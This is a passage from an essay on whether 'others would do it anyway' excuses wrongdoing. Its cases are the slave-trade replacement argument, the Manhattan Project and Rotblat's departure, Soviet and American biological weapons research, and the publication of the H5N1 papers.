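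The principle doesn't apply where there is a sharp threshold, as in an election, where votes beyond a majority change nothing. It also doesn't answer someone who says that another person is waiting to take his place. If a hundred-and-first bandit will take any bean that another leaves, a bandit who takes none leaves the victims no better off. Glover thinks that only consequences matter, so he accepts that an act which really makes no difference isn't wrong. But he warns that such acts are rarer than people think, because small effects can spiral. Each voter who deserts a losing party gives others a reason to desert it too. Pitt hoped for a similar but beneficial spiral among the slave-trading nations.

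Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman changed whether the man died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. If British and French merchants both stood ready to buy the same captives, they were in much the same position, because the captives would have gone free only if both had held back.

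One problem is deciding which acts belong to the set. The two gunmen and a passer-by eating a sandwich are also a group whose acts together killed the man. Parfit deals with this by picking the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which leaves out the passer-by. A harder problem is that his principle implies that the British merchant acts wrongly, but not that anyone would benefit if the merchant alone stopped. People who think the point of morality is to make lives go better may find this unsatisfying.

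Shelly Kagan's 2011 article *Do I Make a Difference?* tries to satisfy them. Kagan argues that a person who seems to make no difference usually has a small chance of making a large one. Take a merchant who sends out another ship each time planters have ordered 304 more people, which SlaveVoyages gives as the average number on board. A planter who orders one person doesn't know how close the merchant is to the next 304. His order has a 1 in 304 chance of being the one that sends the ship, and if it does, 304 people lose their freedom. The expected harm is

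(1/304) × 304 = 1 person.

The planter's order will probably change nothing, but its expected harm is the same as if the merchant fetched captives one at a time. If rival ships would bring two of every three captives that the merchant did not, the expected harm would fall to a third of the harm done to one person, which is still a great deal to weigh against the planter's profit.

Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). Kagan's calculation requires a point at which one more act triggers the harm. He thinks there must always be one, since otherwise a series of acts that each made no difference could not add up to a harm. Nefsky argues that he hasn't shown this. Hunger, for example, comes in vague degrees, and there may be no single bean whose loss makes a villager worse off in a way that matters. If so, Kagan can't multiply a small chance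 of triggering a large harm by the size of that harm.

Her objection is more convincing for beans than for slave ships, because a ship either sails or stays in port. But the calculation for ships has its own weakness, because it assumes the planter knows nothing about the merchant's orders. If he knew that the merchant was still 200 orders short, he would know that his order alone would not send a ship, though Parfit could still condemn him for joining the other buyers.

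### Who carried people after 1807

SlaveVoyages estimates how many people boarded slave ships in Africa under each flag. These are its figures in thousands:

| Flag | 1776–1800 | 1801–1825 | 1826–1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 749 | 284 | 0 |
| Portugal and Brazil | 673 | 1,161 | 1,300 |
| Spain and Uruguay | 6 | 168 | 401 |
| France | 433 | 136 | 68 |
| United States | 67 | 110 | 2 |
| Netherlands, Denmark and the Baltic | 80 | 19 | under 1 |
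| **All flags** | **2,009** | **1,877** | **1,771** |

The middle period includes the last years of the legal British trade, so the first and third give a cleaner comparison. Ships under other flags carried about 1,260,000 people in the first period and 1,771,000 in the third. This increase of 511,000 offset about 68 percent of the 749,000 people that British ships had carried.

Pitt was right to expect little from France but badly wrong about Portugal and Spain, whose merchants found the capital he thought they lacked. Together with the Brazilians, they increased the number of people they carried by over a million, more than Britain had carried in the first period. The total still fell by about 238,000, or 12 percent, because most other countries carried far fewer. Kaufmann and Pape's claim that the trade continued "almost unabated" is stronger than their own figures support. They count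 771,000 arrivals in the 1790s and an average of 525,000 people shipped per decade from 1811 to 1850, about a third less. SlaveVoyages' estimates for the later decades are higher, so the fall was probably smaller.

These comparisons can't show how much of the change was due to abolition. The number of people carried on Portuguese and Brazilian ships had already grown by 27 percent between the third and fourth quarters of the eighteenth century. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about 1.09 million in 1826–1850 even without British abolition. On that assumption, only about 209,000 of the 1.3 million were above the earlier trend, and some of those may have replaced captives once carried on French ships rather than British ones. By the 1830s the Royal Navy was also trying to stop the ships, which reduced the total and makes replacement look weaker than it would have been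 if Britain had only withdrawn from the trade.

Foreign carriers also couldn't simply take over British routes, because the 1807 law banned imports into Britain's West Indian colonies. Much of the replacement happened through the sugar market instead. Kaufmann and Pape report that British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly 25 percent in the 35 years after abolition, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 percent. When a Cuban planter bought more captives to grow sugar that Jamaica no longer supplied, he took over part of the British trade.

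Counts of voyages are less useful here. In Eltis (2001), *The Volume and Structure of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, British ships account for 43 percent of recorded voyages over the whole history of the trade, and Portuguese and Brazilian ships for 27 percent. But in SlaveVoyages' later estimates of people, Britain's share is 26 percent and the Portuguese and Brazilian share is 47 percent. The gap suggests that voyage records were much more complete for Britain than for its main successors. At 304 people per ship, the estimates imply that Portuguese and Brazilian voyages rose from roughly 2,200 in 1776–1800 to 4,300 in 1826–1850. The estimates also involve some guesswork. Eltis and Lachance (2010) explain in *Estimates of the Size and Direction of Transatlantic Slave Trade* that few voyages left complete information about their route and number of captives, so researchers often had to infer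 it.

A ship's flag also doesn't show who paid for the voyage. British investors could have put money into a Spanish ship, and captains often changed flags to avoid arrest. These totals also don't show whether foreign crews were crueller, because they count the people who were taken aboard in Africa and leave out how they lived or died afterwards.

### Sixty years of suppression

Britain expected other countries to follow its example quickly, but they did not, and it spent decades pressing them to end their slave trades. It negotiated treaties that let its navy search foreign ships, paid some governments to cooperate, and kept squadrons off West Africa, South America and the Caribbean. When persuasion failed, it used force, searching Portuguese ships without permission from 1839 and Brazilian ones from 1845. Under British coercion, Brazil enforced its own ban on slave imports in 1850 and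 Cuba did so in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the trade, and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest.

They estimate that all this cost Britain an average of 1.78 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Only 0.05 percentage points was spent on the navy, diplomacy and the courts. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up or lost, including 0.55 points from the slave trade itself and 0.54 from exports to the West Indies. The total also includes compensation to planters after Parliament freed the slaves in British colonies in 1833, so it covers more than the cost of leaving the trade. The items they list add up to 1.95 percent, perhaps because some overlap. About 5,000 British people also died, mainly from disease.

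Opponents of the patrols tried to end them. Gwee and Tan examined the parliamentary votes and found that members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Kaufmann and Pape give more weight to party politics. They also stress that many abolitionists were religious Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who feared that God would punish the country for its sins. Wilberforce warned of the same punishment in his *Letter*. The replacement argument has little appeal for anyone who believes this, since French slave trading would not reduce Britain's punishment for its own.

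The replacement argument depended on other nations' conduct staying the same, and for about forty years this was closer to the truth than Pitt's hopes. In the longer run it was wrong, because Britain could do more than end its own trade and wait for others to follow. The navy's campaign would have made little sense while British merchants were still buying captives, and other governments could easily have accused Britain of hypocrisy. Even after 1807, many French and American observers suspected that the patrols were a cover for British control of the seas. By the mid-1840s, according to a chapter of *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), an international consensus was forming that slavery was a crime against humanity.

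Few other countries had Britain's options. Denmark had decided on gradual abolition shortly before Pitt spoke, but the Baltic carriers, Denmark among them, together took only about 2 percent of the captives in the last quarter of the eighteenth century. Denmark's withdrawal could hardly have changed the total, and its navy could not have forced Portugal or Spain to stop. A Danish minister could have defended the decision better with Parfit's principle, or with Pitt's view that the trade was too wicked to take part in whatever other nations did.

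## The Manhattan Project and the fear of a German bomb

The physicists who urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb feared a German weapon that didn't exist, and they had little idea how close Germany was to making one. Pitt's opponents, by contrast, could see French and Dutch ships buying captives.

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom at the end of 1938. The following summer Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt. In the letter of 2 August 1939, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reproduces, Einstein warned that a single uranium bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. He thought such bombs conceivable but far from certain. Einstein (1939) closed by noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that a senior official's son worked at a Berlin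 institute that was repeating American research on uranium. These facts showed that Germany was interested in uranium, but not that it was building a bomb.

The following March, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, made a fuller case to the British government. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (1940), they estimated that about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would be enough for a bomb that could destroy the centre of a big city. They had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of this, but the underlying physics was public. They argued that no shelter would protect many people, so the best reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Making one would take months at best, so Britain could not wait until it knew that Germany had one. They wanted production to start at once, even if Britain did not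 intend to use the bomb to attack anyone. They added that the bomb would probably kill many civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use.

This argument is closer to Kavka's defensive violation than to the worse-actor argument, though Britain stood to lose its cities rather than a contract. George would keep his rival out of the laboratory by taking the job, but a British bomb would not prevent Germany from building its own. It could only make Germany less likely to use it.

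### What Germany was doing

Many people on the Allied side believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Unless they had positive knowledge to the contrary, American officials assumed that the best German scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of German industry. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the uranium research in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence reports and based his warning on the assumption that German physicists were as capable as his own.

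Compton was largely right about the German physicists but wrong about the bomb. They knew that one was possible, but the German authorities judged that it would take an immense effort and come too late for the war, and thought the Americans were unlikely to succeed. *The Race for the Bomb*, on the same museum's website, dates this conclusion to the end of 1942, the year American fears peaked. Germany continued modest reactor research but never built the factories that a bomb required.

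Compton had inferred what Germany was doing from what it was able to do. That was a reasonable guess in 1940, when a bomb looked cheap and seemed to need only a pound of enriched uranium. But the Hiroshima bomb needed about 140 pounds, and the plants that enriched the uranium were enormous. Frisch and Peierls had warned that a German plant might be too small to attract attention, in which case failing to find one would prove little. Once the Americans knew how big their own plants had to be, finding nothing similar in Germany became much better evidence that it was not building a bomb.

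### Acting before a threat is imminent

The ethics of war offers the closest thing to a worked-out theory of acting on such fears. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, calls defence pre-emptive when it forestalls an imminent attack, such as one by an army massing at the border, and preventive when the feared attack is further off. International law clearly forbids preventive war, and lawyers dispute whether it permits even pre-emptive attacks.

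Frisch and Peierls needed less justification than a state that starts a preventive war, because building a bomb is not an attack and Britain was already at war with Germany in 1940. But they too wanted to do something dangerous because of what an enemy might do later.

The best defence of acting early begins with McMahan's observation that all defence is in one sense preventive, since nobody can defend himself against harm he has already suffered. An attack in progress matters mainly as evidence that more harm is coming, and other evidence can sometimes be just as good. McMahan imagines a patient who will be completely paralysed in about a week. An old enemy threatens to kill the patient then, and the patient finds the plan written in the enemy's diary. The police don't believe the patient, and only one hospital can keep him alive. If he waits until the attack is imminent, he won't be able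 to move. McMahan thinks the patient is permitted to kill his enemy now.

Britain in 1940 would also have been helpless if it had waited. Frisch and Peierls even understated the danger of waiting. They hoped separating the uranium might take months, but the United States, with far more money and factories, needed about three years after starting its full-scale effort in 1942. If Britain had begun only when a German bomb was ready, Germany could have threatened British cities for years without fear of a reply. Frisch and Peierls had much weaker evidence than the patient, who had read the diary. But they were also proposing much less than killing someone, and Britain could stop if they turned out to be wrong.

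Some philosophers would go further and allow certain preventive wars. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, doubts that traditional just war theory forbids them absolutely. McMahan himself concludes that such a war can be just in principle but very rarely is in practice, partly because the people it kills may have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack.

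This worry applies to deterrence too. A threat to destroy Berlin is a threat against the children who live there. If Britain meant it, it was prepared to kill them in certain circumstances. If Britain was bluffing, it had to hide this from Germany, and probably from most of its own officials, who might then carry out the threat.

### Why one side cannot keep the permission to itself

The philosopher David Luban asks what would happen if a rule allowed preventive war in general. Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, takes the rule to be that a state may attack an emerging threat whenever fighting now is better than waiting. He has four objections:

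1. The rule permits far too many wars. During the Cold War it would have allowed either superpower to strike first if it saw a good opportunity, and today it would allow India and Pakistan to attack each other.
2. It applies mainly where people judge badly. Leaders can't measure a distant threat with any precision, and even the rival's leaders may not know what they will do in a few years. After a preventive war, nobody can find out whether the threat was real.
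3. It makes rivals more dangerous to each other. If India may attack Pakistan because of what Pakistan might do, Pakistan has a new reason to fear India, and so a new justification for attacking first.
4. Governments can exaggerate a threat in bad faith.

Luban puts less weight on bad faith because the other three objections hold even when everyone is honest. The third objection explains why a state can't claim this permission for itself alone. If a state acts because a rival may become dangerous, it becomes dangerous to that rival, which can then give the same reason for acting.

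Something similar happened with the bomb, although it did not lead to an attack. Frisch and Peierls wanted their work kept secret to avoid giving German scientists ideas, and American physicists stopped publishing on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the subject had vanished from Western journals and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. His reasoning was as good as Compton's, and he happened to be right. He wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a Soviet bomb.

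Luban allows an exception for what he calls rogue states, for which his model is Hitler's Germany. Such a state is militaristic, has an ideology that favours violence and a record of acting on it, and is building up the means to threaten others. Its attack may be almost certain even if it is a year away. Luban suggests treating an attack as imminent if it is probable enough, say 80 percent, however far off it is.

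He adds an important qualification. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance of attacking in any given year. The chance that it attacks at some point within *N* years is

1 − 0.9^*N*,

which passes 80 percent shortly after the fifteenth year. By this method almost any tense relationship would eventually count as an imminent attack. Luban therefore wants evidence of what the rival intends, and a small risk added up over many years does not provide it. He also limits the exception to the state under threat, so that third parties can't use it.

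Germany met Luban's description by 1940. It had overrun Poland, and Hitler had stated his aims publicly for years. But any country that Germany threatened could claim the exception, and Britain could hardly deny it to the Soviet Union after Germany invaded Soviet territory in 1941.

### What the fear of Germany could justify

If the fear of a German bomb permitted Britain and the United States to build one, it permitted only what was needed to meet that threat, and only while the threat lasted. Similarly, a homeowner who may hold a burglar at gunpoint may not hold him for a month or turn the gun on a neighbour. So the Allies could build a bomb and threaten to retaliate with it, but the fear of a German bomb gave them no reason to drop one on a country that had no such weapon.

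Fear of what an enemy might do can easily turn into plans to do it first. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes a May 1943 letter to the physicist Enrico Fermi from Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The letter discussed poisoning food with radioactive strontium, which the Allies had considered a possible German threat. Oppenheimer thought they should not attempt it unless they could kill half a million men, a threshold that had nothing to do with deterrence.

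Some invented figures show how the case for building depended on the threat. Suppose that in 1942 an official puts the chance of a German bomb at 10 percent, expects it to kill a million people if the Allies can't reply, and thinks that a counter-threat would halve the chance of its use. The Allied bomb would then save

0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 50,000

lives on average. But once the bomb exists, his own side might use it for some other purpose. If that would cost 200,000 lives, building it saves lives overall only if the chance of such use is below 25 percent. Now suppose that by late 1944 the chance of a German bomb has fallen to 0.1 percent. The expected saving is down to 500 lives, and finishing the bomb is worthwhile only if the chance of other use is below a quarter of one percent. The physicists of 1940 said a good deal about the German risk but very little about this one.

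The threat faded gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but he refused to treat this as settled while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

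The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to find out what German scientists had done. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read captured papers in Strasbourg. According to HistoryNet, the papers showed that the Germans had not begun to separate uranium-235 and had never achieved a chain reaction. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in any reasonable time. Groves was not fully convinced until the Allies captured the German scientists and their materials the following spring.

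Groves had a point, because intelligence agencies miss things and a mistake could have been catastrophic. But if a permission lasts until no doubt remains, it may never end. Blum and Luban's *Unsatisfying Wars* begins with a similar demand in President George W. Bush's pledge that the war on terror would not end until every terrorist group of global reach had been defeated. Even if a 10 percent chance of a German bomb was enough to justify starting the project, a tiny chance should not have justified continuing it on the same grounds.

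### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, took the condition seriously. Shortly before the war he had shown his calculations to Ludwik Wertenstein, his former supervisor in Warsaw. In extracts in Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*, Rotblat recalls that Wertenstein would never have done such work himself but would not advise him either way. Rotblat put his scruples aside after Germany overran Poland. *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) explains that he had persuaded himself that only an Allied bomb and a threat to retaliate could stop the Germans from using theirs. He never thought the Allies should use their bomb, even against Germany.

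In March 1944, over dinner at Los Alamos, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the fight against Germany. He had also seen how long the work was taking the Americans, which made it unlikely that Germany would finish first. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. He told Maurizi in *IL MIO NO ALL’ATOMICA* that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, informed him in November that Germany had abandoned its project. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

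Security officers nearly stopped Rotblat from leaving. They had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that much of it was fabricated, but the intelligence chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Wisor would want someone in Rotblat's position to condemn the work publicly. Rotblat could not, so his example had no chance of persuading his colleagues while it might still have mattered.

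Rotblat later came to doubt his original reason for joining. He thought deterrence would not have worked on Hitler, whose last order from the Berlin bunker might well have been to destroy London, whatever happened to Germany afterwards. This is a serious problem for the German-bomb justification, because the qualities that put Hitler's Germany within Luban's exception also made it hard to deter. However, Germany never used its large stocks of nerve gas against Allied armies or cities, and fear of retaliation may have been one reason. Deterrence would also have required Germany to know about the Allied bomb. After the war, British intelligence secretly recorded captured German physicists, and according to *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), their conversations suggest that they had never had specific information about the Allied project.

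### The reasons for carrying on

Rotblat gives several reasons why other scientists stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some agreed with him about the project but feared for their careers. Most scientists, he writes, had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He told Maurizi that his colleagues had not seen the intelligence he had seen, which would excuse those who still feared a German bomb that winter. But everyone knew of Germany's surrender in May 1945, ten weeks before the test in New Mexico.

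One reason Rotblat reports was some scientists' moral argument that the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save many American lives. In an interview transcript held by the National Security Archive, he said the idea that the bomb was needed as a deterrent had gradually given way to the idea that it needed to be used.

A person can have a good new reason to continue after the first no longer applies, but this one was a reason to drop the bomb on people, so it needed a much stronger defence than a reason to own it. Only a lesser-evil justification could be strong enough, and it would fail if the Allies could end the war by less terrible means. Frisch and Peierls had doubted that Britain could decently use such a weapon even in a war against Hitler.

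In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck proposed an alternative. Glenn Seaborg, a member, told the Academy of Achievement that they wanted to demonstrate the bomb to Japanese observers on an uninhabited island, hoping the emperor would then surrender. A panel of physicists that included Oppenheimer advised the government that a technical demonstration was unlikely to end the war. The bomb might have failed to explode, or the observers might not have been impressed. The following month Szilard, who had done as much as anyone to start the project, organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the detailed terms the Allies would impose and still refused to surrender.

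Szilard's two positions are consistent. In 1939 he wanted a bomb because Germany might build one, and by July 1945 Germany had surrendered. Truman may never have seen the petition, and according to Physics Today, the government heeded neither the petition nor the Franck Report. Historians still disagree about whether the bombs shortened the war and whether Japan would have surrendered soon without them. Even if the bombs did save lives overall, the fear of a German bomb played no part in justifying their use.

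The other reply was that somebody would build the bomb anyway. Franck's committee accepted much of this premise. The scientists wrote in their report, in a passage reprinted in a Grimm Gallery press release, that fear of Germany had been their main motivation, but that the basic facts of nuclear power were common knowledge, in Russia as well. They took this shared knowledge as a reason to seek international control and to avoid starting an arms race with a surprise attack on Japan.

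They drew the better conclusion. Building an American bomb would not stop the Soviets from building their own, and it probably helped them do so sooner. Spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first test in August 1949. Groves could have argued in March 1944 that the United States needed a deterrent against Stalin, much as Frisch and Peierls had argued about Hitler, but he would have needed evidence about Soviet intentions. He could not reuse the evidence about Germany, because if permission to build passed automatically from one feared enemy to the next, it would never end.

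Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation. He thought people tend to abandon their morals once a war starts, so he spent much of the rest of his life trying to prevent one.

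## Biological weapons research under suspicion of a rival

The Soviet Union also built biological weapons to answer an enemy programme that did not exist, even while joining a treaty that banned them. Its officials told their scientists that the United States was cheating on the treaty. Frisch and Peierls sincerely feared a German bomb, but it is much less clear that Soviet leaders believed what they said about the United States.

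President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he acted partly because of a memorandum from the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who argued that an American programme would pioneer techniques that other states could copy. In April 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or keep such weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says that the Soviet Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of its own programme a few months earlier, at the end of 1971. From 1975, when the Convention came into force, the Soviet Union was violating it. The Soviet programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities and employed tens of thousands of people.

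Leitenberg dates the programme to 1928 and says no other country had one at the time. American conduct therefore can't explain why the programme began, though it might explain why it expanded.

### What Soviet scientists heard about America

Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former weapons scientists for their 2012 history of the programme. Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that all the interviewees who had worked in secret laboratories had attended KGB briefings. The KGB told them that the United States was doing offensive research and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism.

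Ken Alibek became deputy head of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that did much of the Soviet research on biological weapons. In Frontline's interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he said he had strongly believed that the Americans had a biological weapons programme until he toured their old sites in 1991 and found them abandoned. Before the trip, one general had told him to bring back evidence that the Americans were making weapons, and another general on the trip threatened to fire subordinates who found none. Someone who sincerely fears a rival's weapons should be glad to learn that the rival has given them up, so these orders suggest that the generals needed the threat. They are weaker evidence of what the leadership had believed twenty years earlier.

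Alibek came to think that the most senior officials must have known all along that the Americans had stopped developing biological weapons. In his memoir, quoted in The New York Review of Books, he calls the American threat a fiction "necessary to instill in us a sense of urgency". He had reason to prefer a story in which others deceived him, since he won promotion for his work and admitted enjoying research he knew could kill people. But Zilinskas also thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence would have known, though they would not necessarily have told the officers and officials below them.

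Those officers had some grounds for suspicion. In 1970 an American army journal published an article on weapons that might harm only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas points out that in the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have signalled official approval, so Soviet readers could easily have taken it for American policy.

American agencies also planted false evidence, using a double agent after Nixon's announcement to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake". Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them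 suggesting that it may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. But Leitenberg testified two years later that, judging from his interviews, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the Convention. The Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained never mention it, but this is weak evidence because the earliest paper dates from 1986.

Ambition may explain more of the Soviet programme than fear does. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, worried that Soviet biology was falling behind the West, and he had access to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Former colleagues credit him with saying that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but he thinks Ovchinnikov probably won over the generals by arguing that the Americans were likely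 to use genetic engineering to make weapons. Some officers thought biological weapons were pointless for a country with so many nuclear ones, and the possibility of a secret American programme was a good answer to that objection.

Many of the scientists therefore sincerely held the belief, though for some of the people who spread it, it was probably a pretext. A young microbiologist who trusted the KGB had almost no way of checking what it told him, which is a partial excuse. But the programme would have been impermissible even if the briefings had been accurate. The Convention allows a state to take a complaint to the UN Security Council or, if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, to withdraw on three months' notice. The Americans could have vetoed action by the Council, but they couldn't have stopped the Soviet Union from withdrawing.

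The weapons also could not deter an American attack while Moscow denied having them. Alibek told Frontline that the targets would have included New York and Chicago, but Leitenberg found that the delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so the targets would have been in Europe and China. If he is right, the weapons endangered people in China because of something the Americans had supposedly done.

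### The American projects of 2001

On 4 September 2001 Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, revealed secret American research that imitated the main steps a state or a terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal. Brugger, in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, describes three projects:

- The CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed biological bomb, which it feared was for sale. The model had no fuse.
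- The Defense Department built a small production plant in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy, to see how easy this was and whether outsiders could detect it. The plant made only harmless substitutes.
- The department also planned to make a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reportedly developed, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. It had asked Russia for a sample and not received one.

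The White House acknowledged the research and said it was purely defensive, RFE/RL (2001) reported. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called this reading of the Convention a "gross misrepresentation". *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* reports that officials approved the bomb project over the objections of a State Department legal adviser. An army laboratory had earlier declined the anthrax work because it might infringe the Convention.

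The text of the Convention doesn't settle the dispute. It bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, so a small amount of anthrax for testing a vaccine is probably legal. The clause on weapons makes no such exception for protection and bans equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". The CIA could argue that it designed its model for a test, not for hostile use. Its critics could argue that the design was that of a bomb, whatever the CIA wanted it for. The critics' reading seems safer for a treaty meant to keep such bombs from existing.

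Much therefore depends on intent, which outsiders can't observe. In the 1980s Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto reviewed 329 Pentagon-funded biotechnology projects and picked out the 86 that seemed most suited to offense. They thought 23 of these could help an attacker defeat vaccines. But the same experiment could also serve defense. A manager of the research would argue that nobody can rely on a vaccine without knowing what defeats it.

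### How suspicion confirms itself

Secrecy makes this ambiguity much worse. Suppose a Russian analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the United States has an offensive programme, and then discovers an undeclared American laboratory. She believes that 90 percent of states with offensive programmes would have one, but only 20 percent of states whose work is purely defensive. Her estimate should rise to

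(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 53 percent.

She has made no mistake, even if the laboratory only tests vaccines. If her government now opens its own secret laboratory as a precaution, an American analyst who discovers it can do the same calculation. Each side's response then supports the other's suspicion, although neither has built a weapon.

The events of 2001 fit this pattern only in part. The Americans were studying weapons that Soviet scientists really had developed, and Russia still kept three military laboratories closed to foreigners, so American suspicion was far better founded than the KGB's briefings. But the research did cause alarm. The Acronym Institute (2001) lists an Associated Press report from that week headlined "US anthrax plan worries Russians". The United States had also left these projects out of the annual declarations that members of the Convention make to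 reassure one another. A few weeks before the disclosures, it had rejected a draft agreement to strengthen enforcement of the treaty, partly arguing that it would make biodefence very hard.

A fair test of the American defence is whether Washington would have accepted it from anyone else. A European official told Brugger that the United States would have been "the first to point the finger" at similar work in another country. The following May an American under-secretary of state, John Bolton, accused Cuba of having at least a limited offensive research effort, without offering evidence. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, then explained that Cuba had the capacity to conduct such research. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* notes that every country in Europe very likely has the same capacity.

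If the threat from Russia justifies the United States in building model bombs in secret, then the threat from the United States justifies Russia in doing the same. The United States could have claimed a narrower permission, such as one to test vaccines in laboratories that it declares and lets others visit. It could have granted Russia that same permission at little risk to itself.

### What a researcher owes for other people's misuse

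Most biologists work for neither a weapons programme nor a biodefence agency, but their publications may still help someone make a weapon. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, call this the dual-use dilemma, in which the same research can promote health and also give others the means to kill innocent people.

A researcher might say that the misuse is somebody else's act, as Williams says of Pedro, who would shoot the captives for reasons of his own. A terrorist who kills using a published method is the murderer, not the scientist who published it. But the scientist supplied the method, whereas Jim would not have supplied Pedro's rifle. A locksmith who prints instructions for opening the most common lock in his town hasn't burgled anyone, but his neighbours can reasonably ask whether he thought about burglars.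 Miller and Selgelid (2008) hold that scientists should be aware of how others could misuse their work, and should sometimes avoid a project when the potential for harm is great.

This duty depends on what a researcher can foresee. Nearly any discovery in biology could help a poisoner, and a duty to avoid all such discoveries would end medical research. The duty is strongest when the possible harm is very large, few steps separate the result from the harm, and there is a safer way to get most of the benefit.

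In *Biodefence and the Production of Knowledge* (2013), Allen Buchanan and Maureen Kelley argued that framing the debate as a dual-use dilemma distorts it. They argued that it concentrates on the danger that outsiders will misuse the results of well-meant research, and leaves out other values, including the need to limit the power of governments. They would rather design institutions that balance all these values. The Soviet programme supports their argument, because the state that paid for Biopreparat's research intended to use it. A scientist there who worried only about theft would have missed the main danger. But institutions can fail, as Soviet ones did, and individual scientists then have to decide for themselves whether to do the work.

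### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The virus rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses should worry health officials. Critics feared the altered virus might escape, or that someone might use the published methods to recreate it.

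That December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended to about a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication, in part because nobody had a practical way to share the details only with those who needed them. In March the board reviewed revised versions and backed publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months.

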